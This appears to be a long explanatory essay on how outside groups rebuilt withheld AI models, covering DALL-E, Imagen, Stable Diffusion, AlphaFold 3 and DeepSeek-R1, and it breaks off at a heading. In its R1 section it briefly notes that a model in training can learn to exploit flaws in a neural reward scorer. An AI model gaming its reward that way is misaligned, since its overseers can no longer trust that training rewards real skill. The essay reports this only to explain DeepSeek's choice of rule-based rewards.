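1. A first network learns to compress a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, and to turn such a grid back into a picture. Each token has 8,192 possible values. The grid has 192 times fewer numbers than the picture, but loses fine detail such as the texture of fur.
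2. A transformer learns to predict sequences made up of a caption (up to 256 tokens) and its picture (1,024 tokens). OpenAI trained it on 250 million captioned images from the internet.
3. To draw, the transformer takes a caption and predicts the picture's tokens, and the first network turns them into pixels. OpenAI usually drew 512 pictures for each caption and picked the best with CLIP, another of its models, which scores how well a picture matches a caption.

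Training the transformer took 430,000 steps on 1,024 Nvidia V100 chips. Ramesh and colleagues had the most trouble training models with more than a billion weights using 16-bit numbers, a problem Meta's engineers later had with OPT-175B too. DALL-E's gradients varied too much in size for the single scale factor that Meta used, so OpenAI gave each of the network's 128 blocks its own factor. The paper explains this fix at length, but a programmer who tests a reimplementation on a small model may never find out that it is necessary.

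OpenAI published the compression network in late February 2021, around the time of the paper, and had also released versions of CLIP. According to the notes with the code, OpenAI's *DALL-E*, the release does not include the transformer. OpenAI gave no explicit reason for withholding it. In the announcement, OpenAI said only that such models could have broad effects on society, which it planned to study.

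### Diffusion in DALL-E 2 and Imagen

DALL-E 2 and Imagen draw by diffusion instead of predicting picture tokens. During training, the software mixes random noise into a picture, and the network learns to recover the original. Imagen's loss is:

loss = average of w × ‖network(αx + σε, caption) − x‖²

Here x is the picture and ε is the noise. The coefficients α and σ set how much of each goes into the mixture, and w gives some noise levels more weight than others. To generate a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes it a little at a time.

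Both models also use a technique called classifier-free guidance to make pictures follow their captions more closely. The network estimates the noise twice, with and without the caption, and the program combines the two:

guided estimate = g × (estimate with caption) + (1 − g) × (estimate without caption)

The formula exaggerates the difference the caption makes. If the estimates for a pixel are 0.3 with the caption and 0.2 without it, and g is 5, the result is 0.7.

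DALL-E 2 uses CLIP to represent captions and pictures as lists of numbers. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes a network called the prior, which takes a caption and predicts the list CLIP would produce for a matching picture. A diffusion model then generates a small picture from that list, and two more diffusion models enlarge it to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) calls the system "a mixture of GLIDE and CLIP with a lot of engineering behind it". GLIDE was an earlier diffusion model from OpenAI, which had released a small version.

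OpenAI published a paper on DALL-E 2, with training settings in an appendix, but did not release the system's code, weights or data. *Image Generation Models* (2026) puts the training data at about 650 million captioned images. OpenAI first let a limited number of trusted users try the model, to learn about its abilities and limitations. In May, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) said it would add up to 1,000 people a week. OpenAI had released GPT-2 as a series of larger and larger models, but it kept DALL-E 2 on its own computers and gradually admitted more users. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI acknowledged in its risk document that demonstrating the technology could motivate others to invest in it.

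Imagen, introduced in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), is simpler and has no prior. Its text encoder, which turns the caption into numbers, is T5-XXL, a language model trained on text alone that Google had already released. One diffusion model generates an image of 64 by 64 pixels, and two more enlarge it to 1,024 by 1,024. Making the text encoder larger improved the images more than making the diffusion model larger.

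Google withheld Imagen's code and weights and offered no public demo. Saharia and colleagues said this was partly because the model could be misused for harassment and misinformation. They also said the model reproduced social stereotypes, and that an audit of LAION-400M, a public dataset they had used, had found pornography and racist slurs.

### A repository on the first day

Phil Wang, a programmer who publishes as lucidrains, started all three public reimplementations. The creation times come from the records for *DALLE-pytorch* (lucidrains, 2021), *DALLE2-pytorch* (lucidrains, 2022) and *Imagen* (lucidrains, 2022).

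| Model | Announced | Repository created (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | 5 January 2021 | 5 January 2021, 20:35 |
| DALL-E 2 | 6 April 2022 | 7 April 2022, 04:14 |
| Imagen | 23 May 2022 | 23 May 2022, 22:06 |

The DALL-E 2 repository also dates from the day of the announcement in California, where it was still the evening of 6 April.

These times show only when lucidrains began working in public, since a new repository can be empty. He started the first DALL-E repository seven weeks before the paper came out, so he had to work from what he called the "scant details" in OpenAI's blog post. Guesses made from so little information can be wrong. ML Berkeley's *How is it so good ?*, the second part of an explanation of DALL-E, begins by correcting assumptions its author had made about the compression network before the paper was available.

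The code also took a long time to mature. By 2024, 29 people had made 457 changes to the DALL-E repository. One volunteer found "numerous bugs" in the Imagen code, according to the project's page, and another found a "big bug" in how the program passed the noise level of the input to the enlarging network. A third noticed that the network had too few of the shortcuts that carry information past some of its layers. People find silent errors like these only by training the model or reading the code closely. The time to code was therefore less than a day if any public attempt counts, but an unknown number of weeks or months if the code has to be correct.

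### What a rebuilder of Imagen already had

Imagen was quick to reimplement partly because much of it was public before Google announced it.

| Part of Imagen | Available to outsiders in May 2022 |
|---|---|
| T5-XXL text encoder, 4.6 billion weights | Yes, with trained weights |
| Basic diffusion network | Yes, as code for the earlier OpenAI model that Google adapted |
| Classifier-free guidance | Yes, as a published method |
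| Adding noise to small pictures before enlarging them | Yes, as a published method, with pseudocode in the Imagen paper |
| Dynamic thresholding, which stops strong guidance from oversaturating colours | New, with pseudocode in the paper |
| Efficient U-Net, a faster enlarging network | New, with diagrams and settings in the paper |
| LAION-400M, about 400 million captioned images | Yes |
| Google's internal data, about 460 million captioned images | No |
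| Trained weights of the three diffusion models, 3 billion in all | No |

The text encoder accounts for about 60% of Imagen's 7.6 billion weights. Anyone could load it with Hugging Face Transformers, and lucidrains wrote that it was "pretty much taken care of". Imagen's new methods needed little code. The paper's pseudocode for dynamic thresholding, for example, has two short steps. At each sampling step, the program finds a value s such that nearly all pixel values lie between −s and s. If s is greater than 1, the program clips the rest to that range and divides every pixel value by s.

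Google declined to release Imagen's code, but the paper's appendix lists many of its settings in Python. At least one appears to be wrong. The learning rate schedule rises to 0.0001 and then ends at 2,500,000, which is the number of training steps and was probably copied there by mistake. A programmer who knows the field would use a final value near zero, but software that copied the settings literally would make training fail.

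Withholding the code therefore gave Google little protection. The remaining obstacles were the data and the training. Each diffusion model was trained for 2.5 million steps, the first on 256 of Google's TPU v4 chips and the other two on 128 each. On the Imagen page, the stated hope is likewise that the code "reduces the work to just finding the necessary compute" and adding a curated dataset.

### Code without weights

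A repository without trained weights can't produce useful images, because an untrained diffusion network only turns noise into more noise. The example on lucidrains's Imagen page runs every step of the method, but uses random numbers in place of training images. It includes comments instructing users to "get a lot of" training data and repeat the training step "many many many many" times.

People could easily mistake published code for a trained model. In *Google's Imagen uses larger text encoder*, a forum post, a reader noted that a repository was already up and hoped to try an open version on the same prompts as DALL-E 2. On the Imagen page, the answer to whether trained models existed was "not at the moment", with a prediction that someone would probably release one within the year. That answer was still there after the repository's last recorded update, in October 2024.

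People trained some models with the other two repositories, mostly on a small scale. One user trained a DALL-E with six layers on 2,000 landscape photographs, and another trained one with two layers on 50,000 fashion pictures for 24 hours. OpenAI trained its 64-layer model on 250 million pictures. LAION, a volunteer group that builds open datasets and models, trained and published versions of DALL-E 2's prior. The decoder, which generates the picture, had worked in small experiments but was still in test runs, so users could not type a caption and get a picture of DALL-E 2's quality.

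### The first trained rebuilds

Other groups trained complete models and released the weights, usually with their own code:

| Original | Trained open model | Released | Delay after the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | DALL-E mini | July 2021 | 6 months |
| DALL-E | ruDALL-E | November 2021 | 10 months |
| DALL-E 2 | Karlo | December 2022 | 8 months |
| Imagen | DeepFloyd IF | April 2023 | 11 months |

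Volunteers built DALL-E mini at a community event run by Hugging Face and Google. According to *RenAIssance* (2023), it is 27 times smaller than DALL-E, which would be about 0.4 billion weights. The volunteers trained it on about 15 million captioned images, using a single eight-core TPU machine for three days. They saved effort by starting from an existing image compressor and BART, a published language model. The model's pictures were recognisable but crude, with smeared faces. The Russian bank Sber built ruDALL-E, whose first public version had 1.3 billion weights and took captions in Russian.

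CogView, from Tsinghua University, came closer to DALL-E. Its developers described it in May 2021, less than five months after OpenAI announced DALL-E, and later released the weights. The model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 30 million images with Chinese captions. Like OpenAI, its developers had trouble with 16-bit numbers, but they solved it by rearranging calculations inside the network instead of copying OpenAI's separate scale factors. A capable group could therefore solve one of DALL-E's most difficult engineering problems without OpenAI's code.

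Researchers usually compare such models by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image classifier turns thousands of generated and real pictures into lists of features, and FID measures how far apart the two collections are, so lower is better. CogView's developers reported scores of 27.1 for CogView and 27.5 for DALL-E. But Saharia and colleagues list DALL-E at 17.89, so the score depends heavily on how a group runs the test. CogView's result therefore supports only the claim that the two models are roughly equal.

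In Saharia and colleagues' comparison, DALL-E 2 had an FID of 10.39 and Imagen 7.27. DeepFloyd IF, developed by a group at the start-up Stability AI, follows Imagen's design closely, and its developers reported an FID of 6.66. It uses the same T5-XXL encoder and the same sequence of enlargements, but its first diffusion network has 4.3 billion weights, about twice as many as Imagen's. When the developers released the model, they had not published its final enlarging network and suggested using another model for that step. By FID, DeepFloyd IF matched Imagen about 11 months after Imagen was published.

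FID alone is not enough to tell whether DeepFloyd IF was as good as Imagen. Saharia and colleagues trained versions of Imagen with two text encoders, T5-XXL and CLIP. The two versions had about the same FID, but on a harder set of prompts people preferred the T5-XXL version's pictures in all 11 categories. Google had not released Imagen, so people outside the company could not compare it with DeepFloyd IF this way on prompts of their own choice.

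The South Korean company Kakao Brain reimplemented DALL-E 2's prior and decoder in a model called Karlo, which used one of OpenAI's released versions of CLIP. The company trained Karlo on about 115 million captioned images, roughly a sixth of the number used for DALL-E 2. By the time Karlo was released, many users had moved to a different kind of model.

DALL-E's original weights remained unavailable long after these reimplementations appeared. *Food-500 Cap* (2023), which tested image generators on food pictures, therefore used two small public reimplementations instead. Results from such substitutes may not apply to the original.

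### LAION-5B

*From paintbrush to pixel* (2023) names the gathering of many good image-caption pairs as one of the struggles in training these models. OpenAI and Google did this work privately. LAION did it in public, first with LAION-400M in 2021 and then with LAION-5B in March 2022. Its method for the larger dataset was:

1. Search Common Crawl for images with alternative text, the short description that a web page can attach to a picture.
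2. Download the images and drop those that are very small or have almost no text.
3. Use CLIP to turn each image and its text into lists of numbers, and measure the similarity between the two.
4. Keep an English pair if the similarity is at least 0.28. For other languages, use a multilingual version of CLIP and a threshold of 0.26.
5. Publish the links and the text, but not the images themselves.

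This filtering reduced more than 50 billion candidates to 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.3 billion are in English. Using software instead of human reviewers made the project affordable for volunteers, but it also let through material that a person would have rejected. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that the dataset contained links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024.

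The third step relied on CLIP, which OpenAI had released. Karlo also used CLIP to represent images as numbers, and Stable Diffusion, the first open model to rival DALL-E 2, used CLIP's text encoder. OpenAI had withheld its image generators, but CLIP helped others collect the data and build competing models. This is another example of what Cottier calls a diffusion cascade.

### Stable Diffusion

On 22 August 2022, Stability AI and researchers at LMU Munich and Runway released Stable Diffusion with its code and weights. The release came four and a half months after DALL-E 2 and three months after Imagen, and well before the direct reimplementations of either model. The model could run on a home computer with a good graphics card.

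Stable Diffusion was a larger version of latent diffusion, a method that researchers in Munich had published in December 2021, before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 or Google announced Imagen. A previously trained network first compresses the picture, as in the original DALL-E, but into continuous numbers instead of tokens. The compressed version of a 512-by-512-pixel picture has 1/48 as many numbers as the original. The diffusion network learns to remove noise from this version, which takes much less computing than working on the full picture, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

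The published method had looked weaker than the withheld ones. When Saharia and colleagues tested Imagen against an earlier latent diffusion model, people strongly preferred Imagen's pictures. But the Munich group already had working code and a trained model to improve on, and LAION had supplied a much larger dataset. The group also took the idea of a fixed, ready-made text encoder from Google, and in its notes it compares Stable Diffusion's use of one with Imagen's.

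Training Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, or about 24 days on the 256 chips the developers used. Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, put the cost at $600,000 at market prices, or $4 per chip-hour. The estimate in later papers is $320,000, based on about $2 per chip-hour. Both figures cover only the final training, not earlier experiments, salaries or the cost of making CLIP and LAION-5B.

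Version 1.5, released that October, had an FID of 9.62 in later comparisons, slightly better than DALL-E 2's 10.39 but worse than Imagen's 7.27. By this measure, outsiders matched DALL-E 2 within about half a year, without copying it. Counting only direct copies would put the delay at eight months or more, and would repeat the mistake of counting only exact copies of GPT-3.

Programmers also had less reason to copy published models directly. lucidrains had already announced on the DALL-E 2 project's page on 23 May, less than seven weeks after starting it, that Imagen was better and simpler and that some of the planned work would move to it. Once Stable Diffusion was available, programmers could improve a working model instead of spending hundreds of thousands of dollars to finish an older design. Stability AI had also sponsored lucidrains's repositories, but the first complete model it paid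 for and released was Stable Diffusion.

Google refused to release Imagen, which kept that model from people who might misuse it, but within three months they had access to another capable image generator, Stable Diffusion. Google had also cited the contents of LAION-400M as a reason for caution, and Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on a larger dataset that LAION had built in much the same way.

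### Training costs since 2022

Later groups trained models of roughly this quality for far less:

| Model | Date | Reported training cost | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | $320,000 | 9.62 |
| MosaicML's retraining of Stable Diffusion 2 | April 2023 | under $50,000 | not comparable |
| PixArt-α | September 2023 | $28,400 | 7.32 |
| Sony AI's "micro-budget" model | July 2024 | $1,890 | 12.7 |

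MosaicML, a company that sold training software, kept the design of Stable Diffusion 2 and mainly made the training more efficient. For example, it ran the picture compressor and the text encoder once for each training example and stored the results, instead of rerunning them at every pass. PixArt-α's developers changed more: they replaced the diffusion network with a transformer, started from a model that could already draw common objects, and used another AI model to write fuller captions for the training pictures. PixArt-α needed only 25 million pictures and came within 0.05 of Imagen's score.

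The Sony AI researchers hid most of each picture from the main network for much of the training, so that it had less to process. Their $1,890 paid for 2.6 days on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model's score is worse than Stable Diffusion's and close to the 12.24 that Saharia and colleagues list for GLIDE, so it is not an equivalent replacement. Some of its 37 million training pictures were synthetic, so it learned partly from the output of earlier image models. All these projects used text encoders and picture compressors that others had paid to train, and anyone who had to rebuild them would spend much more.

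Developers of new open models still spend large sums, but they get better models for the money. In November 2025 Alibaba released the weights of Z-Image, a 6-billion-parameter model, and put its training cost at about $630,000. That is close to Mostaque's figure for Stable Diffusion, but Z-Image makes more realistic pictures, which can include legible English and Chinese text. The same month Black Forest Labs, a company founded by several of Stable Diffusion's creators, published a 32-billion-parameter version of its FLUX.2 model under a licence that restricts commercial use.

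The leading closed systems now do more than generate images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a mode that reasons about a request, searches the web for current information and can make several images from one prompt. A group reimplementing this mode would need a capable language model and search tools as well as an image generator.

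## AlphaFold 3, published without its code

AlphaFold 3 applies diffusion, the method behind Imagen and DALL-E 2, to the positions of atoms in molecules. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, predicted the shapes of single proteins so well that its developers at Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But proteins do much of their work by attaching to other molecules, and AlphaFold 3 can predict how a protein fits together with DNA, RNA, ions or a small molecule such as a drug. A chemist could use it to predict how a candidate drug might fit into its target before making the drug, and many researchers wanted to run such predictions in large numbers.

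In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) tested the model on PoseBusters, a set of 428 structures in which a protein is bound to a small molecule. They counted a prediction as successful if the molecule's atoms were typically less than 2 ångströms (two ten-millionths of a millimetre) from their true positions. AlphaFold 3 succeeded about 76% of the time, clearly beating older docking programs, even though those programs start with information from the solved structure.

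### What DeepMind released

The paper appeared in Nature on 8 May 2024. Its supplement contains pseudocode for the model's algorithms, diagrams of the network, and tables of input features and training hyperparameters. The training data came from free public sources, mainly the Protein Data Bank, an archive of experimentally determined structures. DeepMind withheld the code and the weights. It instead offered a free website for non-commercial use only, which allowed each user ten predictions a day and a restricted choice of small molecules.

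Pseudocode sets out an algorithm step by step in a notation between mathematics and a programming language. No computer can run it, but it settles many questions that a description in prose leaves open. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, quote this line for one layer of AlphaFold 3's diffusion network:

a ← AttentionPairBias(a) + ConditionedTransitionBlock(a)

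Here a holds the numbers that represent each token, which is usually an amino acid, a DNA or RNA base, or a single atom. The layer applies two operations to the same input and adds the results. A phrase such as "attention followed by a transition block" would have suggested something different. Wohlwend and colleagues thought the published order was unusual and changed it:

a ← a + AttentionPairBias(a)
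a ← a + ConditionedTransitionBlock(a)

In the revised design, the second operation can use the result of the first, and each step keeps a copy of its input, which makes a deep network easier to train. This change shows that the supplement was detailed enough for outsiders to improve the design as well as copy it. They also argued that AlphaFold 3's training procedure could in theory reach a loss near zero and still generate bad structures. They devised a fix, but it made little difference to their final model.

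### The open letter and DeepMind's reasons

Within days, ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, complained in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that Nature had published claims nobody outside the company could check. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The AlphaFold 3 website did not accept new drug-like molecules, so users could not test one of the paper's central claims. The scientists predicted that turning the pseudocode into working code of similar quality would take "months of effort", and doubted that anyone could fully validate the new code without proper access to the original. More than 1,000 scientists signed the letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*.

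The limit of ten predictions a day made the paper hard to check. For its results on antibodies, DeepMind ran the model from 1,000 random starting points for each structure and kept the prediction with the highest confidence score. Nobody could repeat that test through the website in a reasonable time.

DeepMind said it withheld the code because offering the model through a website struck the right balance between access for researchers and its business interests, according to a Nature news report reprinted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off whose staff helped develop the model, was using it to find drugs.

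The safety argument came from the journal. Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal considers biosecurity in its decisions about code and may accept pseudocode instead (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). That July, ASBMB's opinion article *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* pointed out that DeepMind itself had not given safety as a reason.

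The restrictions fit the commercial explanation better than fear of misuse. DeepMind barred commercial users and kept novel drug-like molecules off the website, which protected Isomorphic Labs' business. If it had mainly feared misuse, it probably wouldn't have published pseudocode that a skilled group could turn into a working model within months. DeepMind may also have had private safety concerns, but its public explanation doesn't depend on them.

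Soon after the criticism began, DeepMind promised to release the model within six months. On 11 November 2024 it published the code for running AlphaFold 3 and let academic researchers request the weights. Goddard (2024) told colleagues in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that approval took two to three days.

| Artefact | May 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Paper, pseudocode, hyperparameters | Same |
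| Code for running the model | Withheld | Public, for non-commercial use |
| Code for training the model | Withheld | Withheld |
| Weights | Withheld | On request, for non-commercial academic use |
| Experimental structures | Already public | Already public |

Nature's *Addendum* to the paper, published on 27 November, refers only to the "inference code", the code for running the model. Companies that wanted to use AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs and researchers who wanted to retrain it were no better off than in May.

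### Four rebuilds in eight months

By the time DeepMind released its code, two other groups had already published models of the same kind. Two more followed by January 2025.

| Model | Builder | Released | Delay | Terms of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | PaddleHelix, a team at the Chinese company Baidu | August 2024 | under 4 months | Academic research |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, an American start-up | September 2024 | 4 months | Code and weights at first non-commercial, website open to companies |
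| Boltz-1 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and partners | November 2024 | 6 months | MIT licence, any use |
| Protenix | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | January 2025 | 8 months | Apache 2.0 for the current version, any use |

The HelixFold3 team set out to replicate AlphaFold 3 and reported comparable accuracy for proteins, DNA, RNA and common small molecules. They limited the first release to academic research, so it was of little use to drug companies.

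Companies got an alternative on 9 September, when the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1. *Introducing Chai-1* (2024) reported a success rate of 77% on PoseBusters, compared with AlphaFold 3's 76%. On 428 structures, that difference is about four predictions, so the result supports a claim that Chai-1 is as good as AlphaFold 3, but not that it is better. Chai Discovery said the model took "a few months of intense work", as the letter's authors had expected. The preprint, *Chai-1* (2024), restricted the downloadable code and weights to non-commercial use but let companies use the website for drug discovery. The company later put the code and weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. If the PoseBusters result is a fair guide, drug companies waited only four months for a model about as good as AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind had withheld from them.

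Boltz-1 was more open, as its developers released the training code, weights, processed data and tests for any use. Their preprint appeared about a week after DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code. By May 2025 they had compared Boltz-1 directly with AlphaFold 3, running both models and Chai-1 with the same number of sampling steps on 541 recent structures and on 66 from CASP15, a 2022 prediction contest.

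AlphaFold 3 was slightly better than both rebuilds at predicting the positions of neighbouring atoms. Wohlwend and colleagues think this was because DeepMind used extra training data for RNA and DNA. The differences in predicting contacts between proteins, and between proteins and small molecules, were within the margin of error.

The rebuilds' predictions were less physically plausible than AlphaFold 3's. A prediction can put a molecule in nearly the right place and still have overlapping atoms or impossible bond angles, which makes it useless for some later calculations. On the larger test set, 58% of AlphaFold 3's predictions passed all the physical checks, compared with 43% for Boltz-1 and about 27% for Chai-1. After access to AlphaFold 3 revealed this gap, the Boltz group added a correction that steers each prediction away from impossible shapes as the diffusion process runs. The correction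 raised the pass rate to 97% with about the same accuracy, and it didn't require retraining the main model.

Protenix's developers called it a "comprehensive reproduction" of AlphaFold 3 in their report, *Protenix*. They tested it on PoseBusters, on proteins unlike those in the training data, and on RNA from CASP15, and reported results among the best available. They also published training code, which DeepMind still had not done.

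The rebuilds still did worse on antibodies. According to a review, *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, AlphaFold 3 succeeded 47.9% of the time on the antibody part of FoldBench, a later public test, well ahead of the other models. Averages over many kinds of molecule had hidden this difference.

### Why rebuilding took months

The groups that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 had a precise description of it and could train on public data. DeepMind had trained the model on experimental structures from a public archive, published up to 30 September 2021, and Boltz-1's developers used the same archive and cut-off date. They prepared the other main input, groups of related protein sequences, with a free search tool. The groups that copied DALL-E 2, by contrast, had to find a substitute for OpenAI's private collection of images.

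Earlier work had also supplied much of the rest. DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2's weights and the code for running it, but not the code for training it. A group of outside researchers therefore built OpenFold, a version that anyone could train. They reconstructed the training data as well, trained the model from scratch and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Boltz-1 inherited two things from this project:

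- **Training data.** About 270,000 predicted structures, with their related sequences, supplemented the experimental ones. DeepMind had also trained AlphaFold 3 partly on structures predicted by its earlier models, so a rebuilder without OpenFold's collection would have had to generate a similar one.
- **Code.** A routine from OpenFold splits one of the network's most memory-hungry operations into smaller pieces so that larger molecules fit on a chip. The Boltz group extended it to other parts of the model.

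AlphaFold 3's design was simpler than AlphaFold 2's. AlphaFold 2 tracked the orientation of every amino acid and needed carefully tuned penalties for chemically impossible structures. Abramson and colleagues replaced this with a fairly standard diffusion network that works directly on atoms' positions. A programmer who had built an image generator would have recognised much of it.

Training was expensive for a university but cheap by the standards of large language models. AlphaFold 3 has roughly 500 million weights, a third as many as the full GPT-2. It needs more computing than its size suggests because much of the network works on every pair of tokens, and the computation for that part grows with the cube of the number of tokens.

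Nvidia reports that training OpenFold took just over eight days on 128 of its A100 chips. That is about 25,000 chip-hours, or $50,000 at the $2 an hour used in later estimates for Stable Diffusion. Wohlwend and colleagues trained Boltz-1's main model for 68,000 steps of 128 examples, or 8.7 million examples in total. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 for nearly 150,000 steps of 256 examples, or about 38 million. Wohlwend and colleagues estimate that this took around four times as much computing as Boltz-1. They credit some of the saving to their own improvements, but they lacked the resources to test each one separately at full size and relied on trials with a smaller network. Gabriele Corso, one of Boltz-1's lead developers, told Lab Manager that the team had separated essential resources from those that were "merely advantageous".

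### Open structure predictors in 2025 and 2026

Later developers built on these reimplementations. In June 2025 the Boltz group and its partners released *Boltz-2*, which also predicts how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein. Drug developers need this information, and AlphaFold 3 does not predict it. According to *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction*, Boltz-2 predicted structures more accurately than Boltz-1 but slightly less accurately than AlphaFold 3. That October the OpenFold project released its own version, OpenFold3. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* identifies the chair of the project's executive committee as a drug company executive, which suggests that industry still wanted a model it could use freely.

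Researchers also used the Boltz code for new methods. *SimpleFold* (2025), which presents a simpler protein predictor, thanks the Boltz-1 team for publishing its code. Nvidia engineers used the Boltz models to demonstrate *Fold-CP* (2026), which splits the computation for a single very large molecule across several chips.

DeepMind's terms still affect what researchers can share. *Blitz* (2026) presents faster versions of AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, and announces plans to publish the new weights for Boltz-2 but not those derived from AlphaFold 3. Anyone who wants to use its AlphaFold 3 code must get the original weights from DeepMind. The terms also forbid using AlphaFold 3's predictions to train other models.

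By late 2026 open models had overtaken AlphaFold 3 on antibodies, where it once had a clear lead. In *Beyond AlphaFold 3*, Ramon, Cheruku and colleagues (2026) tested five models on the same 200 antibody structures and took the best-ranked of 50 predictions from each model. They scored the contact between the antibody and its target from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.23 as acceptable.

| Model | Terms for the weights | Median score | Acceptable predictions |
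|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDDE | Any use (Apache 2.0) | 0.61 | 64.0% |
| Protenix-v2 | Any use (Apache 2.0) | 0.52 | 60.5% |
| ESMFold2 | Any use (MIT) | 0.46 | 54.0% |
| AlphaFold 3 | Non-commercial | 0.39 | 53.5% |
| ESMFold2-fast | Any use (MIT) | 0.23 | 50.0% |

OpenDDE and Protenix-v2 outperform AlphaFold 3 by statistically significant margins, though Protenix-v2's is only just significant. All five models were trained on experimental structures published by the same date in 2021, so newer structures do not explain the difference. However, OpenDDE's confidence often stayed high when Ramon and colleagues paired an antibody with the wrong target.

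Matching AlphaFold 3 on most common tests therefore took four to six months, and clearly beating it on antibodies took about two and a half years. These delays are measured against the model DeepMind described in 2024. Isomorphic Labs has had the same two and a half years to improve its private tools, which public benchmarks cannot include because outsiders cannot run them.

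## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

The groups that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 had pages of pseudocode to work from. But when OpenAI announced o1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024, it withheld the method as well as the code, weights and data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that matched o1 in mathematics, and described how the model was trained. Other groups then tried to rebuild R1 from that description.

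### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), mostly reports results. One test was the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12% of the 2024 questions, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. When OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, the figure rose to 83%.

OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Two graphs showed o1's AIME accuracy rising steadily with the computing used for this training and with the computing used to reason about each question. OpenAI said the model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and drop approaches that were not working. The company did not explain what it rewarded, which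 algorithm it used or which problems it trained the model on.

OpenAI also hid most of o1's reasoning. It published a few examples, but users saw only a summary written by the model. Its reasons included user experience, the option of monitoring the unedited reasoning, and "competitive advantage". A rival that could collect the full reasoning could have trained its own model to imitate it.

### Rule-checked rewards and GRPO

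DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion weights that it had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical report, describes two models built on it. The first, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without human examples of reasoning:

1. The training program gives the model a question whose answer software can check, such as a maths problem or a programming exercise.
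2. The model writes 16 separate responses, each with its reasoning followed by a final answer.
3. Fixed rules score each response. The program compares a maths answer with the known solution, or runs submitted code on test cases. It also rewards responses that keep the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
4. An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares the 16 scores.
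5. Training changes the weights so that the better responses become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

DeepSeek chose fixed rules to score answers because, in long training runs, a model can learn to exploit flaws in a neural network that does the scoring.

For each response, GRPO computes a number called the advantage:

advantage = (response's reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

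Suppose the model writes four responses to a question, only the first is correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct response has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.6. If three of the four were correct, each correct response would have an advantage of only about 0.6, so a correct response counts for more when correct responses are rare. If all four were correct, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

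GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well a half-finished response will turn out. That is hard to predict when the reasoning is long, because the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory and computation.

GRPO also limits how far one update can push the model. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its old one, and A the advantage. Training tries to raise the average of

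min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

minus a small penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model. The clip function moves any value outside the range to the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, training gains nothing by raising the probability of a token in a correct response by more than 20% in one update.

During training, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and the right format, but R1-Zero still developed the self-correction that OpenAI had described in o1.

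R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it on thousands of tidied-up responses from R1-Zero. It then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language, and collected about 600,000 correct reasoning examples from the resulting model. It fine-tuned V3-Base on those examples and 200,000 others for tasks such as writing and translation. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless responses.

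All this took 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, not counting trials on a smaller model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of the base model at about $6 million, so teaching the model to reason cost about a twentieth as much as training the base model. Computing power had been the main obstacle to rebuilding GPT-3, but a company that already had a strong language model in 2024 mostly needed to know how to teach it to reason.

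### How close R1 came to o1

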